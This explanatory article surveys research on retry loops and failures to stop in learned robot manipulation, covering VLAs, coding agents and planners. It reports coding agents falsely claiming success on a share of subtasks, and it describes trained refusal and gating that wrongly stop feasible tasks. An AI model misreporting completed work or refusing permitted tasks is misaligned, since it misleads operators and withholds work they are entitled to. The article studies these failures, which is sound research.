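# Endless, escalating and damaging retries in learned robot manipulation

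## What is a retry loop, and when does retrying become harmful?

Robot manipulation means using a robot arm to handle objects, for example to grasp a cup, push a plug into a socket, or set a part down in its tray. In learned manipulation, a policy controls the arm. A policy is a learned model that turns camera images and other sensor readings into robot commands. Engineers usually train one by steering the arm through a task many times and fitting the model to the recordings. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, so it takes an instruction in words along with the images. A coding agent is a general-purpose AI agent that controls the arm by writing code or issuing motion commands, without any policy trained on the robot.

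Learned manipulation systems sometimes miss. The gripper closes on air, or the plug catches on the rim of the socket, and the robot tries again. Each try at a task or step is an attempt. An episode is one whole run on a task and may include many attempts. Trying again is often the right response, but it becomes a retry loop when the robot keeps attempting the same step with no check on whether it should continue.

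Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded a small, clear case. They assembled an SO-101, an open-source six-motor arm, and trained two policies for it. *Place* carries a cube from a taped square on the table to a tray, and *retrieve* carries it back. Each task sets up the other, so the arm can practise without a person resetting the scene. A short program, the scheduler, locates the cube with a camera and starts the matching policy. If the cube is in neither the square nor the tray, the scheduler calls a person.

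The first unattended session lasted ten minutes and held 11 episodes, each a single attempt in the scheduler's terms. Six succeeded, and a person had to step in once. Episodes 5 to 9 included two complete cycles with nobody watching. Then *retrieve* failed twice in a row from the same state. Both times the gripper hovered 1 to 2 cm above the cube without coming down far enough to grasp it. The cube was still in the tray, so the scheduler selected *retrieve* again. It would have kept doing so, at 48 seconds an attempt, because in the paper's words "it had no other action to take".

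Successful attempts in that session took between 18 and 40 seconds. The five failures took 242 of the 434 seconds during which a policy was running, or 56%. They averaged just over 48 seconds each, and the time limit was 48 seconds, so practically every failure ran until the limit.

### The layers of a learned robot system

Nothing had broken in that session. Each part of the system did its job, and ending the series of attempts was no part's job.

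The top layer is the instruction, which for a VLA is a sentence such as "put the cube in the tray". The SO-101's policies take no sentence, so the scheduler sets the goal by choosing between *place* and *retrieve*. Neither form of instruction specifies how many attempts to make. Coding agents can receive much fuller instructions, with rules for stopping, but those rules may favour persistence. The prompt in *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) allows a robot agent to give up only when the task is "truly impossible in the current episode", and it lists a single missed grasp, a failed placement and elapsed effort among the insufficient reasons. Each new attempt must be meaningfully different, and repeated failure of different strategies counts as proof of impossibility once no safe strategy is left. Until the task is shown to be impossible, the agent must continue within its call budget,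 so the hard stop is in another layer.

The policy then usually returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that it predicts at once and the robot executes before the next prediction. The SO-101's policies predict 100 actions at a time, about six seconds of movement for that arm. The actions are motor positions, so a policy like this has no output for "finished" or "hopeless" and returns more motion whatever the camera shows.

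The software around the policy keeps the arm moving. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-source library that supports the SO-101 and other low-cost arms. The library can compute the next chunk of actions while the arm is still executing the current one, so the arm never idles waiting for more. In the paper's test, this cut the average time per task from 13.75 to 9.70 seconds. It also means that the arm keeps moving unless another layer of the system stops it. In the paper's example program for streaming a policy's actions to a robot, the control loop starts with a task description, and the only exit in the code is a keyboard interrupt from a person.

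The low-level controller sits below the policy and turns each commanded position into motor effort. Engineers can limit its force, current or speed, which makes it the natural place to catch a collision. But it has no information about the task. A gripper hovering above a cube touches nothing and follows its commands, so no force limit trips. *CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) closes part of this gap with a small failure detector that runs on the robot-side controller, separately from the policy, and reads touch and joint signals. After sustained evidence of a blocked plug or lost wiping contact, the detector switches the policy into a correction, then switches it back once the plug is free or contact is restored. The detector only starts and ends corrections, so if they keep failing, limits of five retries and three minutes end the trial.

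That leaves the outer program, which starts and ends episodes. On the SO-101, it cut off every attempt after 800 control steps, the 48 seconds mentioned above. The scheduler then chose the next task based only on where the cube was. The program logged each failure, but no rule used the log, so nothing limited how many 48-second attempts the robot could make.

An outer program can limit retries without any change to the policy. Wang, Hosseinzadeh and Dayoub (2026), in *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring*, argue that failures are common in real use but are rarely reported in a usable form to the layer that decides what to do next. They wrapped an existing learned grasping skill in a program that uses the gripper's signals to label each attempt as a success, an empty grasp, a slip, a weak grasp, a stall or a timeout. After an empty grasp, the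 program automatically retries once, and if that fails too, it asks the user. After any other failure, it stops by default. The labels are sometimes wrong. In a controlled test, the monitor recognised 43 of 50 empty grasps. But the program also counts its retries and stops at a limit, even when the labels are wrong.

With a coding agent the layers partly merge, since one model both chooses the motions and declares the task done. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 22 simulated tasks, lets an episode run until the agent declares it finished or runs out of simulation steps or clock time. Agents incorrectly claimed success on 24 to 39% of the subtasks they attempted, depending on the agent. They also made the opposite error of continuing too long. On a five-task subset, many failures of the strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came from stalling on a wrong approach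 until it ran out of steps or time.

### Three harms

An endless loop wastes time. The SO-101 pilot is a nearly pure example. The gripper never reached the cube, the cube stayed in the tray, and each attempt was no more dangerous or likely to succeed than the last. Every attempt took 48 seconds and a full excursion of the arm.

In an escalating loop, the robot keeps increasing its force or speed. This can happen when a plug sits slightly off its socket and the commands keep moving the target deeper while the rim holds the plug back. Escalation can happen within a single attempt. A force limit may stop the escalation completely but leave the robot pressing gently on the same rim indefinitely, which is an endless loop.

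A damaging loop leaves the objects, the robot or the scene worse after each attempt. This can happen within a few short attempts and without high force. In later sessions on the SO-101, most failed *place* attempts ended early because the gripper opened over the tray and the cube landed beside the tray. Some cubes ended up out of reach. This state is irreversible, meaning the robot cannot restore the conditions the task needs without help.

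These harms can occur separately, so a measurement that detects one can miss another. Telrandhe and Sharma record three measurements for every attempt: its duration in seconds, the number of human interventions, and the joint travel, which is the sum of all changes in joint angle and serves as a proxy for motor wear. These measure wasted time well, and the intervention count includes the times a person had to fetch a cube. But escalation would barely register, because an arm pushing against a fixed obstacle hardly moves, so its joint travel stays close to zero while the load on its motors increases. Telrandhe and Sharma acknowledge that they have not yet related joint travel to motor current or temperature.

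### Why retrying is worth having

Retrying can raise a robot's success rate. In real-robot tests by Jin and colleagues, allowing up to five retries increased success from 50% to 80% on plug insertion and from 80% to 100% on whiteboard wiping, with each figure based on 20 trials.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts do not influence one another, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

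1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the same quantity pass@k, a common measure for AI agents. For the plug, where *p* = 0.5, the formula predicts a 75% chance of success within two attempts, 87.5% within three, and 98% within six (one try and five retries). The measured success rate was 80%. The three-minute limit on each trial may explain part of the shortfall, since it may have ended some trials before the sixth attempt. But the formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that the scene is the same each time, and both assumptions are regularly false for real robots.

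Retries are most clearly not independent when the policy receives the same input each time and so does the same thing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Remember What Changes the Odds*, describe a robot at rest beside a button, where the camera image can look identical before a press, after a failed press and after a successful one. They prove a limit for a step with two possible strategies, only one of which works, where the policy's best guess is right with probability *ρ*. If a failure leaves the whole input to the next decision unchanged, a deterministic policy makes the same guess again, and its chance of ever completing the step stays at *ρ* or below no matter how often it retries. The chance of completing *N* such steps is at most *ρ*^*N*. The limit does not strictly apply to a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, but such a policy may still repeat nearly the same action.

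Hand-written retries can fail in the same way. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a coding agent added a second grasp to its own control program. This retry ran in about 20% of episodes but did not raise the success rate. It used the same 1.5 cm correction as the first attempt, so it could repeat the miss.

Independence also fails when some scenes are harder than others. Suppose half of all scenes are infeasible, meaning that no action available to the robot can complete the task, and the robot succeeds 80% of the time in the rest. Its average success rate on the first attempt is 40%, so the formula predicts 92% after five attempts. The true figure is about 50%, and no number of retries will raise it above 50%, because each failure is evidence that the scene is infeasible.

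Measured results often fall short of the formula in this way. GPT-6 Astra, tested by Sharma and colleagues, completed 34% of subtasks within one try, 43% within two and 50% after five or more. Independent attempts would have given 56% after two and 87% after five. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the percentages include subtasks it never reached, and an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded doesn't try again. Those caveats less easily explain the behaviour of a weaker agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, which, after a wrong approach, repeated a wrong approach on 76% of its retries and recovered 2% of the time. For learned policies, *CoachSI* (2026) reports that 97% of continuations from a stall, in which the robot keeps acting without progress, made no further progress within 320 steps.

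The outcome of a retry does not always depend on the failure before it. In *GraRe* (2026), a paper on choosing among candidate grasps, 21 of the 25 attempts that followed a failed grasp succeeded. In one case, a brush slipped from the gripper, and the next grasp closed on it at an angle about 81 degrees different. In the later SO-101 sessions, a *place* attempt straight after a failed one also succeeded about as often as any other.

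A failed attempt can move objects, so the next one may not face the same scene. In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrote its control program every 50 steps in simulation. Of 75 pick-and-place episodes, 55 contained a failed grasp; the agent recovered in 15 and never secured the object in the other 40. In those 40 it kept approaching, and some of the near-misses nudged the object. An episode can also leave the arm in a position the policy was not trained to start from. The SO-101's *place* policy worked when Telrandhe and Sharma ran it on its own but failed five times out of five inside the practice loop. It failed because every demonstration had begun from a fixed home pose, while each episode in the loop began with the arm wherever the last one had left it. Sending the arm home between episodes removed the problem.

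The formula avoids both problems if the single *p* is replaced with a separate *p*ᵢ for each attempt, the chance that attempt *i* succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). The decision to retry depends only on the next attempt's chance of success, weighed against that attempt's downsides. Telrandhe and Sharma write this as a reward of one for a success, minus a weighted sum of the seconds, the joint travel and the human interventions, with weights that the operator chooses. Retrying becomes harmful when the expected reward of the next attempt drops below zero. At 48 seconds an attempt, a success chance of 0.6 means 80 seconds of robot time per success, while a chance of 0.05 means 16 minutes, not counting the wear or the risk to the cube.

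## Why does a learned policy keep trying a task that cannot be done?

Whether a retry is sensible depends on its chance of success, but most policies compute only the next movement and never estimate that chance. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, trace this to how VLAs are trained, with every input paired with an action that a person demonstrated. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some teams also delete the steps in which the arm stands still. The data therefore contain no example of a robot holding still because it had nothing useful to do, so the policy returns a chunk of motion for any input.

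Adding a stop output does not solve this by itself, because successful demonstrations only show the robot stopping after it completes the task. *SEES* (2026) describes adding a small output, called a termination head, to a VLA whose other weights stay fixed. The head's training target rises from zero to one over 32 frames around the moment of completion, and the robot ends the task once the head's output stays at 0.95 or above for three consecutive steps. The head can signal that a cube is in the tray, but if the gripper cannot reach the cube, the output will probably stay low, as it does halfway through any normal task.

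In other systems, a second model above the policy decides when to stop. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) covers systems in which a vision-language model gives short instructions to a VLA. It compares three rules for when the vision-language model takes back control: after a fixed number of steps, when a success detector fires, or after the time it predicted the instruction would take. Predicted times worked worst, probably because a VLA's execution time varies too much. A success detector worked well even with moderate errors. But an impossible task never succeeds, so a success detector also needs a time limit.

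Many policies also cannot count their failures, because they see only the current image, and a failed attempt may leave that image unchanged, as with Liu and colleagues' button. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a student's account of six weeks training a household robot, describes a VLA that replanned at every step. Halfway through a doorway it sometimes tried to open the door again, and it once carried a box to a garage and left without putting it down. Making the robot execute a chunk of 50 actions before replanning raised success on navigation tasks from roughly 30% to 100%. The robot then makes fewer decisions, but it still starts each new chunk with no record of earlier failures.

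The same account reports that the robot retried failed actions even though no demonstration showed this. After training on 22 household tasks, it would back away from a failed grasp, reorient and try again, and it would change its angle after hitting a door frame. The evidence is informal, with no count of the retries, and the robot scored 1.78% overall in the competition it was built for. The retries may partly come from ordinary imitation. For a policy without memory, an open gripper near an object after a failed grasp is much like the middle of a normal approach, so copying the demonstrations produces a second try, though this does not explain as easily why the robot backs away first. Whatever the cause, engineers cannot rely on leaving retries out of the data to get a policy that tries only once.

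### Carrying on after success

The missing stop signal also causes failures when the task is possible. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing Precisely*, describe VLAs that complete a task but keep moving until they reach the step limit, so the run counts as a failure. Their remedy, which needs no training, stores camera images from past successes, measures how strongly the current image correlates with each, and stops the arm when the highest correlation passes a threshold.

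They tested it with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. On the LIBERO tasks that test spatial relations, the termination detector alone raised the success rate from 83.2% to 85.6%. A separate module that corrects poor grasps raised it to 87.4%, and the two together raised it to 91.2%. The detector's small gain suggests that missed completions caused few of the failures on these tasks, although a detector that missed many completions would also give a small gain. Like the termination head, the detector recognises only success, and none of its stored images shows a task that has become hopeless.

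### What happens when the instruction is impossible

Jang and colleagues tested whether VLAs hold still when there is nothing they can do. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in one simulated kitchen. The layout and objects are the same for every task, so only the instruction determines which one the robot should do. They ran every condition on the same 200 starting scenes with the same random seeds, changing only the instruction.

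| Type of instruction | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or a paraphrase | "put the bowl on the plate" | Do the task |
| Another task in the same scene | "turn on the stove" | Do that task |
| Empty | no text | Hold still |
| Neutral | "do something", "the sky is blue" | Hold still |
| Nonsense | "xxx" | Hold still |
| Absent object | "open the refrigerator door" | Hold still |
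| Impossible action | "eat the cream cheese", "paint the cabinet red" | Hold still |

The test covered six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five families. Two were NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, one public and one that the researchers fine-tuned. The others were π0.5, SmolVLA, Evo-1 and Fast-WAM. On the original instructions, SmolVLA succeeded 75.5% of the time and the other five each succeeded between 92% and 96% of the time. Each episode lasted up to 300 steps, and after every step the simulator checked whether any of the ten tasks was complete. An episode counted as holding still only if the gripper touched nothing, no task was completed and the arm stayed within 5 cm of its starting position.

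With an empty instruction, each of the six checkpoints moved the robot in all 200 of its episodes. Five of them completed a task that nobody had requested, in 30.5% (Fast-WAM) to 94% (π0.5) of episodes. SmolVLA completed a task in only 2.5% of episodes, but its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of the 200. The checkpoints tended to perform different tasks in identical scenes, which suggests that the behaviour comes from their training.

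Only the two GR00T checkpoints were tested on the impossible actions. They never held still in 400 episodes, and completed some task in the scene in 61% and 73% of them. Jang and colleagues found a similar rate, 63.5%, when they gave their own fine-tuned GR00T instructions about absent objects. When the instruction named a different but feasible task, the two checkpoints completed it in 92% and 96% of episodes. So the instruction selected the task but did not control whether the robot moved. This conclusion rests on one simulated kitchen and two checkpoints with the same architecture, so the rates may not carry over to other VLAs.

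### Doing a different task is a separate failure

Those completions at 61% and 73% are not retry loops, in which a robot keeps pursuing the requested task and keeps failing. A robot told to "eat the cream cheese" that puts a wine bottle on the rack has done the wrong task, but it may have done so on the first try. A limit on attempts ends a loop but does not stop a robot from completing the wrong task at once. Any loops in the GR00T runs must be among the remaining 39% and 27% of episodes, in which the robot moved but completed nothing. The four outcome categories do not show whether it made one long attempt or many short ones.

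*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) gives a clear example of a robot attempting an impossible task. The robot was told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing that had been removed from the scene. Its arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air.

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) studied both failures on a larger scale. They wrote 1,413 variants of LIBERO instructions that were contradictory, named an absent object, assumed a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. They left the scene unchanged, so the simulator could still check whether the robot completed the original task. On average across eight VLAs, the robot completed the original task in 64% of runs where the new instruction named an absent object, and in 47% where it asked for something physically impossible.

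Hou and colleagues then examined runs in which the model did not complete the original task but had succeeded from the same start with a valid instruction. Depending on the model, the gripper on average still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original object, and the size of the movements fell by only 13% to 37%. A robot that had given up would barely have approached the object. The researchers call this pattern "Failed Persistence", and it means that a failed run does not prove refusal. However, the study measured how close the gripper came, not how many times it tried, and individual runs varied widely, so it does not give a rate of retry loops.

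Acting on an impossible instruction can also make the next one impossible. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a VLA called RoboFlamingo that was told to lift an orange block when there was none. It put the red block in a cabinet instead. The next instruction was to lift the red block from the table, which was no longer possible, and the robot kept trying until the time limit. The whole run took 76 seconds.

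### Planners that could refuse but seldom do

Some robots have a vision-language model that writes a plan for other software to carry out. Since such a planner produces text, it can refuse or ask a question without any new output. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested how often planners abstain, which here means withholding execution. They paired 1,250 images from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions in eight categories:

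- **Missing referent:** the object is absent, such as a rubber duck that is not in the scene.
- **Ambiguous referent:** several objects fit the description.
- **Underspecified intent:** for example, "move that over there" with no gesture or earlier conversation.
- **Subjective intent:** the request depends on a preference, such as the user's favourite drink.
- **Physical infeasibility:** for example, putting a keyboard inside a cup.
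- **Missing capability:** the robot lacks a sense it would need, such as smell.
- **Contradictory instructions:** for example, handing over a block without touching it.
- **False premise:** for example, turning off a monitor that is already off.

Not all of these are infeasible tasks. An ambiguous request usually becomes feasible once the user answers a question.

Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robot planning, abstained on 16.5%. On average, the six models abstained on 41.3% of instructions with missing objects and 2.6% of those with ambiguous objects. Physical infeasibility, the category closest to a task that cannot be done, had only 50 instructions, and the six models together abstained in 28 of 300 cases.

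More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning switched off and on 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may lead models to invent workarounds. Among the failures of the larger GPT-5.4, they found 287 plans that depended on a search finding the missing object and 188 that used a physical test, such as squeezing or lifting, in place of a missing sense. On a real robot, such plans could start a long series of attempts.

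The prompt had a far larger effect. The default prompt told the model to describe what it would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented". Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy that abstaining was a valid choice and tested it on 1,000 of the instructions. Abstention rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding an example from each category raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. Much of the original failure to abstain therefore came from the prompt's wording. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%, and the test cannot show how many feasible tasks the models would refuse under the new prompt.

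Similar prompts do not work on VLAs. Jang and colleagues began each prompt with a warning to stay still unless there was a task, but none of the six checkpoints did. The warning also cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. Hou and colleagues tried a prompt to check the task's premises first. Under impossible instructions, the rate at which a VLA called π0-FAST completed the original task fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. The VLAs seem to treat the added sentence as part of the task description, and it can disrupt the behaviour they learned.

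### Training a policy to refuse

Training may teach a VLA to refuse even if prompting cannot. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA on a mix of normal instructions and instructions that named absent objects. When the absent object was plausible, the model learned to suggest a correction, such as asking whether the user meant the jar when there was no safe. When the request was absurd, such as opening "the top elephant", it learned to say that the object was missing and end the interaction. On nine simulated tasks, it caught every plausible false instruction, and it caught all the absurd ones on seven tasks and 80% on the other two. The same VLA without this training caught none.

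Success on feasible tasks averaged 42.7% with the training and 38.7% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. On some tasks it fell, from 40% to 28% on putting money in a safe and from 40% to 32% on both opening a drawer and turning a tap. With 25 runs per task, these are differences of only two or three runs. The success rates also combine failures where the model refused a feasible task with failures where the arm tried but failed to carry it out.

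Song and colleagues built a different kind of system, in which a vision-language model produces either a signal to act, which guides a separate movement policy, or a signal to reject, which stops it. They trained the system with more than 14,000 defective instructions covering wrong colours or textures, wrong shapes or sizes, absent objects, motions the arm cannot make, unsafe requests and nonsense. Each test began with a defective instruction, followed by a series of feasible tasks in unfamiliar wording. The system completed the first feasible task in 74.3% of tests, compared with 80.9% without the defective instruction.

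A separate model can also handle refusal. When Song and colleagues put GPT-4o in front of an existing movement policy to filter instructions, first-task success was 64.3% after a defective instruction and 65.2% without one. The filter protected the policy almost completely from defective instructions, but it could not help the policy understand unfamiliar wording, so overall success was lower. On standard instructions, the trained system completed the first task 95.7% of the time, against 93.8% for the movement policy alone. This shows no visible loss in ordinary performance, although the results again do not separate wrongful refusals from other failures.

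The instructions a policy learns to refuse depend closely on its training examples. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of GR00T with different random seeds, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and making stillness the correct action for those. On the empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx", none of the three completed a task in 1,800 episodes in total, though in two of them the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. Success on ordinary instructions was between 91.5% and 95%, compared with 92.5% for the same model without the replacements. But on sentences about absent objects, all three moved in every episode and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of them. The training had taught them to recognise text that does not look like a command, but not to check whether a command is possible.

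The clearest figures for wrongly refused tasks come from a gate that Jang and colleagues tested. Before the robot moves, the gate compares the policy's first action chunk for the given instruction with its first chunk for an empty one, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. On five checkpoints, it stopped at least 96% of episodes with empty, neutral or nonsense text, and wrongly stopped 0 to 5% of episodes with the original instructions. On π0.5, it wrongly stopped 22% of episodes with the original instructions and let through about a third of those with the instruction "xxx". Jang and colleagues did not test the gate on impossible instructions.

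### When only trying reveals the problem

A robot can see that an object is absent before it moves, but a locked drawer may look exactly like an unlocked one until the robot pulls it. Training a robot to refuse impossible tasks can't teach it to recognise such a drawer from the first image. A robot that refused to pull any drawer that might be locked would be useless, so it should try and, at some point, stop.

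Almost all the evidence above concerns tasks whose infeasibility is apparent from the start. Jang and colleagues used sentences whose impossibility is clear from the words or the scene. Yeke and colleagues used still images, so the model could not discover a problem by acting. Hsieh and colleagues used absent objects, and Song and colleagues' trials on a real arm used two absent objects and a watermelon that was present but out of reach. Hou and colleagues removed any case whose conflict they could not verify from what was observable, so their design excludes locked drawers. These studies show that VLAs often fail to refuse even when the problem is apparent from the start, but they do not measure how a robot responds when its own failed attempts are the only evidence that a task is impossible.

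Training for that case would need different data, with runs in which the robot tries, fails a reasonable number of times and then stops. The policy would also need some record of its attempts, or an external detector, because the drawer may look the same after the tenth pull as before the first. Jang and colleagues' gate could not serve as that detector. By step 75 of an episode, their fine-tuned GR00T produced nearly the same next chunk for almost any two of the ten original instructions, so a gate that compared chunks at that point would also stop robots that were working normally.

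The closest test of hidden infeasibility comes from navigation. In *VLN-NF* (2026), an agent is told to find an object that may not exist, and it can confirm the object's absence only by exploring. When the object is absent, agents can search indefinitely, but simply adding a "not found" action can make them give up before they have looked properly. A manipulation policy with a simple "impossible" output could likewise give up on a stiff drawer after one pull when a second would have opened it.

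## How often do robots get stuck, and do further attempts help?

Whether a robot should pull on a stiff drawer a second time depends on why the first pull failed. If the gripper slipped off the handle, the failure is probably independent, meaning that its cause ended with that attempt and a second pull is as likely to work as the first. If the drawer is locked, the failure is persistent, because the cause remains and the next pull will fail too. A failure can also be persistent because the robot has a wrong plan, has misjudged a shape, or uses a policy that responds to the same image in the same way.

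Researchers can check whether failures are mostly independent or persistent by comparing the success rate of attempts that follow a failure with that of first attempts. The rate stays the same if failures are independent and drops if they persist. A lower rate could mean that the robot repeats its mistakes or that the task was hard all along. This distinction matters little when deciding whether to retry, because the next attempt has poor odds either way.

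### How often robots stop making progress

The 97% figure for stalls in *CoachSI* is the share of continued runs from stalled states that made no further progress. *CoachSI* tested two policies on long household tasks in RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a VLA, and OpenWAM is a policy that predicts upcoming camera frames along with its actions. An episode counted as stalled when no subgoal changed status for 320 steps. *CoachSI* saved 500 stalled states from 15 tasks, restored the simulator to each one, and let the same policy continue six times with different random seeds.

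This probably understates how often policies recover from stalls. All 500 states came from episodes that eventually failed, so the sample leaves out any stall that a policy escaped before finishing the task. The definition of a stall also doesn't require repeated attempts. In one recurring case, the arm was at the right object but did not act on it. The result therefore shows that waiting rarely helped these stalled policies, but not how often retries succeed.

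In *RoboARC*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) counted attempts. They gave seven coding agents 90 simulated physical puzzles, such as separating interlocked parts, threading a rope through holes and assembling IKEA furniture. Each puzzle has a reference solution that passes the automatic grader, so all of them can be solved. The agents had about three hours per puzzle and worked under two conditions. In the "Privileged" condition, an agent could read the simulator's full state and reset the scene as often as it liked. In the "Standard" condition, it had camera images with depth, joint readings and contact forces, and a single episode with no resets. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, solved 86% of the puzzles in the Privileged condition and 43% in the Standard condition.

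The researchers divided each puzzle into steps and looked at where the failed runs ended. They called a step stuck if it took at least a third of the run's clock time, including time spent reading, thinking and writing code, and had at least three failed attempts. A failed run counted as stuck if it ended on such a step. Five of the seven agents logged the times this needs, which gave a sample of 486 failed runs:

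| Condition | Failed runs in the sample | Stuck on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (real-sensor inputs, no resets) | 316 | 169 (53%) |
| Privileged (full state, resets allowed) | 170 | 64 (38%) |

The median failed run had 12 failed attempts on the step where it ended, and a quarter of failed runs had 34 or more. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol tried 28 times to snap a shade onto a base, failed every time, and used 89% of the run on that step. Runs tended to get stuck early. Of the runs that had not passed the first stage of the puzzle, 56% were stuck, compared with 31% of those that had passed at least 60% of the stages.

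Reaching the threshold of a third of the run is a weak sign of trouble by itself. In solved runs, the longest step took a median of 35% of the time, slightly more than the 32% that failed runs spent on their last step. In the transcripts that Wang and colleagues labelled, even solved runs had about ten failed attempts each across all steps, compared with about 29 in failed runs. Some of the runs labelled stuck may therefore have just needed more time, though this is less plausible for those with 30 failures on a single step.

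Learned policies did much worse on these puzzles. Four VLAs attempted the 18 puzzles that suit a single arm, without training on any of the tasks. They solved none in 216 episodes, although the gripper touched the right object in 31% to 61% of episodes, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra solved 43% of the same puzzles from camera images. The analysis of stuck steps covers only the coding agents, so it's unclear how many of the VLA episodes were retry loops and how many were aimless movement.

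### When another attempt helps

Sharma and colleagues designed RoboARCade so that retries carried no penalty except the time they took. They tested four coding agents on every task, with five starting layouts per task. In the prompt, they told the agents, "Fumbling is not failing: you may retry the task as often as you like", within a limit on simulation steps. They also asked the agents to say, before trying again, what had gone wrong. A grader scored each task by its subtasks. To set up a laboratory machine, for example, the agent had to place a plate, close the lid, fasten the latch and turn a knob.

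Retries raised GPT-6 Astra's subtask success from 34% to 50%. The second try added nine percentage points, and all later tries together added seven.

The researchers also sorted failed tries by the first thing that went wrong. In a near miss, the agent had a workable plan but carried it out imprecisely. When placing a beam, for instance, it came within 25 mm and 6 degrees of the target but missed the sideways tolerance of 0.6 mm. In a wrong approach, the plan could not work, as when an agent tried to grasp a cup from above but the arm could not reach it that way. In a few failures, the agent misunderstood the scene and handled the wrong object. The researchers then recorded how the next try at the same subtask ended.

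Some agents appear twice in the results because they used two interfaces. With the image interface, the agent received colour and depth images and sent movements directly to the robot. With the 3D interface, it first positioned a virtual gripper in a reconstruction of the scene.

| Agent and interface | Next try succeeded after a near miss | Next try succeeded after a wrong approach | Next try was another wrong approach, after a wrong approach |
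|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 3D | 9% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5, 3D | 12% | 15% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, images | 27% | 14% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 3D | 37% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, images | 26% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3D | 33% | 22% | 48% |

A retry generally did better after a near miss than after a wrong approach. The gap was at least 11 points for Astra with the 3D interface and for Fable with either interface. But it was only two points for Astra with images, and Opus did slightly better after a wrong approach. Near misses probably tend to help more because they show the agent what to correct. In one successful correction, Astra noted that the opening was "a few millimeters off the peg" and named the direction. After a wrong approach, the agent may learn only that its plan was bad, without learning what would work better.

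The agents differ clearly in the last column, though it does not show whether an agent repeated the same wrong approach or found a new one. After a wrong approach, 47% of Astra's next tries with the 3D interface used a workable plan, counting both successes and near misses, compared with 12% of Sol's. After a failure with the wrong object, no agent succeeded on the next try, but there were at most 14 such retries per model.

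Even after a near miss, the next attempt succeeded less often than a first attempt, so the attempts were not fully independent. Astra's first try succeeded on 34% of all subtasks, a total that includes subtasks it never reached. No agent attempted more than 82% of the subtasks, so Astra's first-try success rate on those it attempted must have been at least 41%. With the 3D interface, the success rate was 33% after a near miss and 22% after a wrong approach. Part of the drop probably reflects harder subtasks, since the easy ones need no retry.

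In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison more directly, on real robots. The tasks were inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping rubbish off a table, fitting a disk into a groove and stacking two cubes. They ran each policy 80 times from a normal start and 80 times from a state staged to look like the moment after a failed attempt, such as a disk held beside the groove it had missed.

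| Training data for each task | Successes from a normal start | Successes from a failed state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successful robot demonstrations | 30 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The same, plus 300 successful human demonstrations | 36 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 50 successful robot demonstrations and 50 robot recoveries | 45 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| The same, plus 300 human recoveries (full method) | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |

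In this test, a policy trained only on successes could often do the task from a normal start but never from a state in which the task had just gone wrong, so its failures were completely persistent. With recovery demonstrations, the difference almost disappeared. The full method learns from recordings of people how large a correction to make, and applies it only when a learned signal indicates that the robot needs to recover. With this method, attempts from a failed state went at least as well as those from a normal start. A failure that is persistent for one policy can therefore be independent for another in the same scene. However, the recovery demonstrations showed the same families of failure as the test, so the results give little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

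The best evidence for independent failures comes from the simple placements on the SO-101 arm and the grasps in *GraRe*. In tasks like these, a slightly different approach to the object may be enough to change the result. The evidence for persistent failures comes mostly from long tasks, tight fits and policies trained without examples of recovery.

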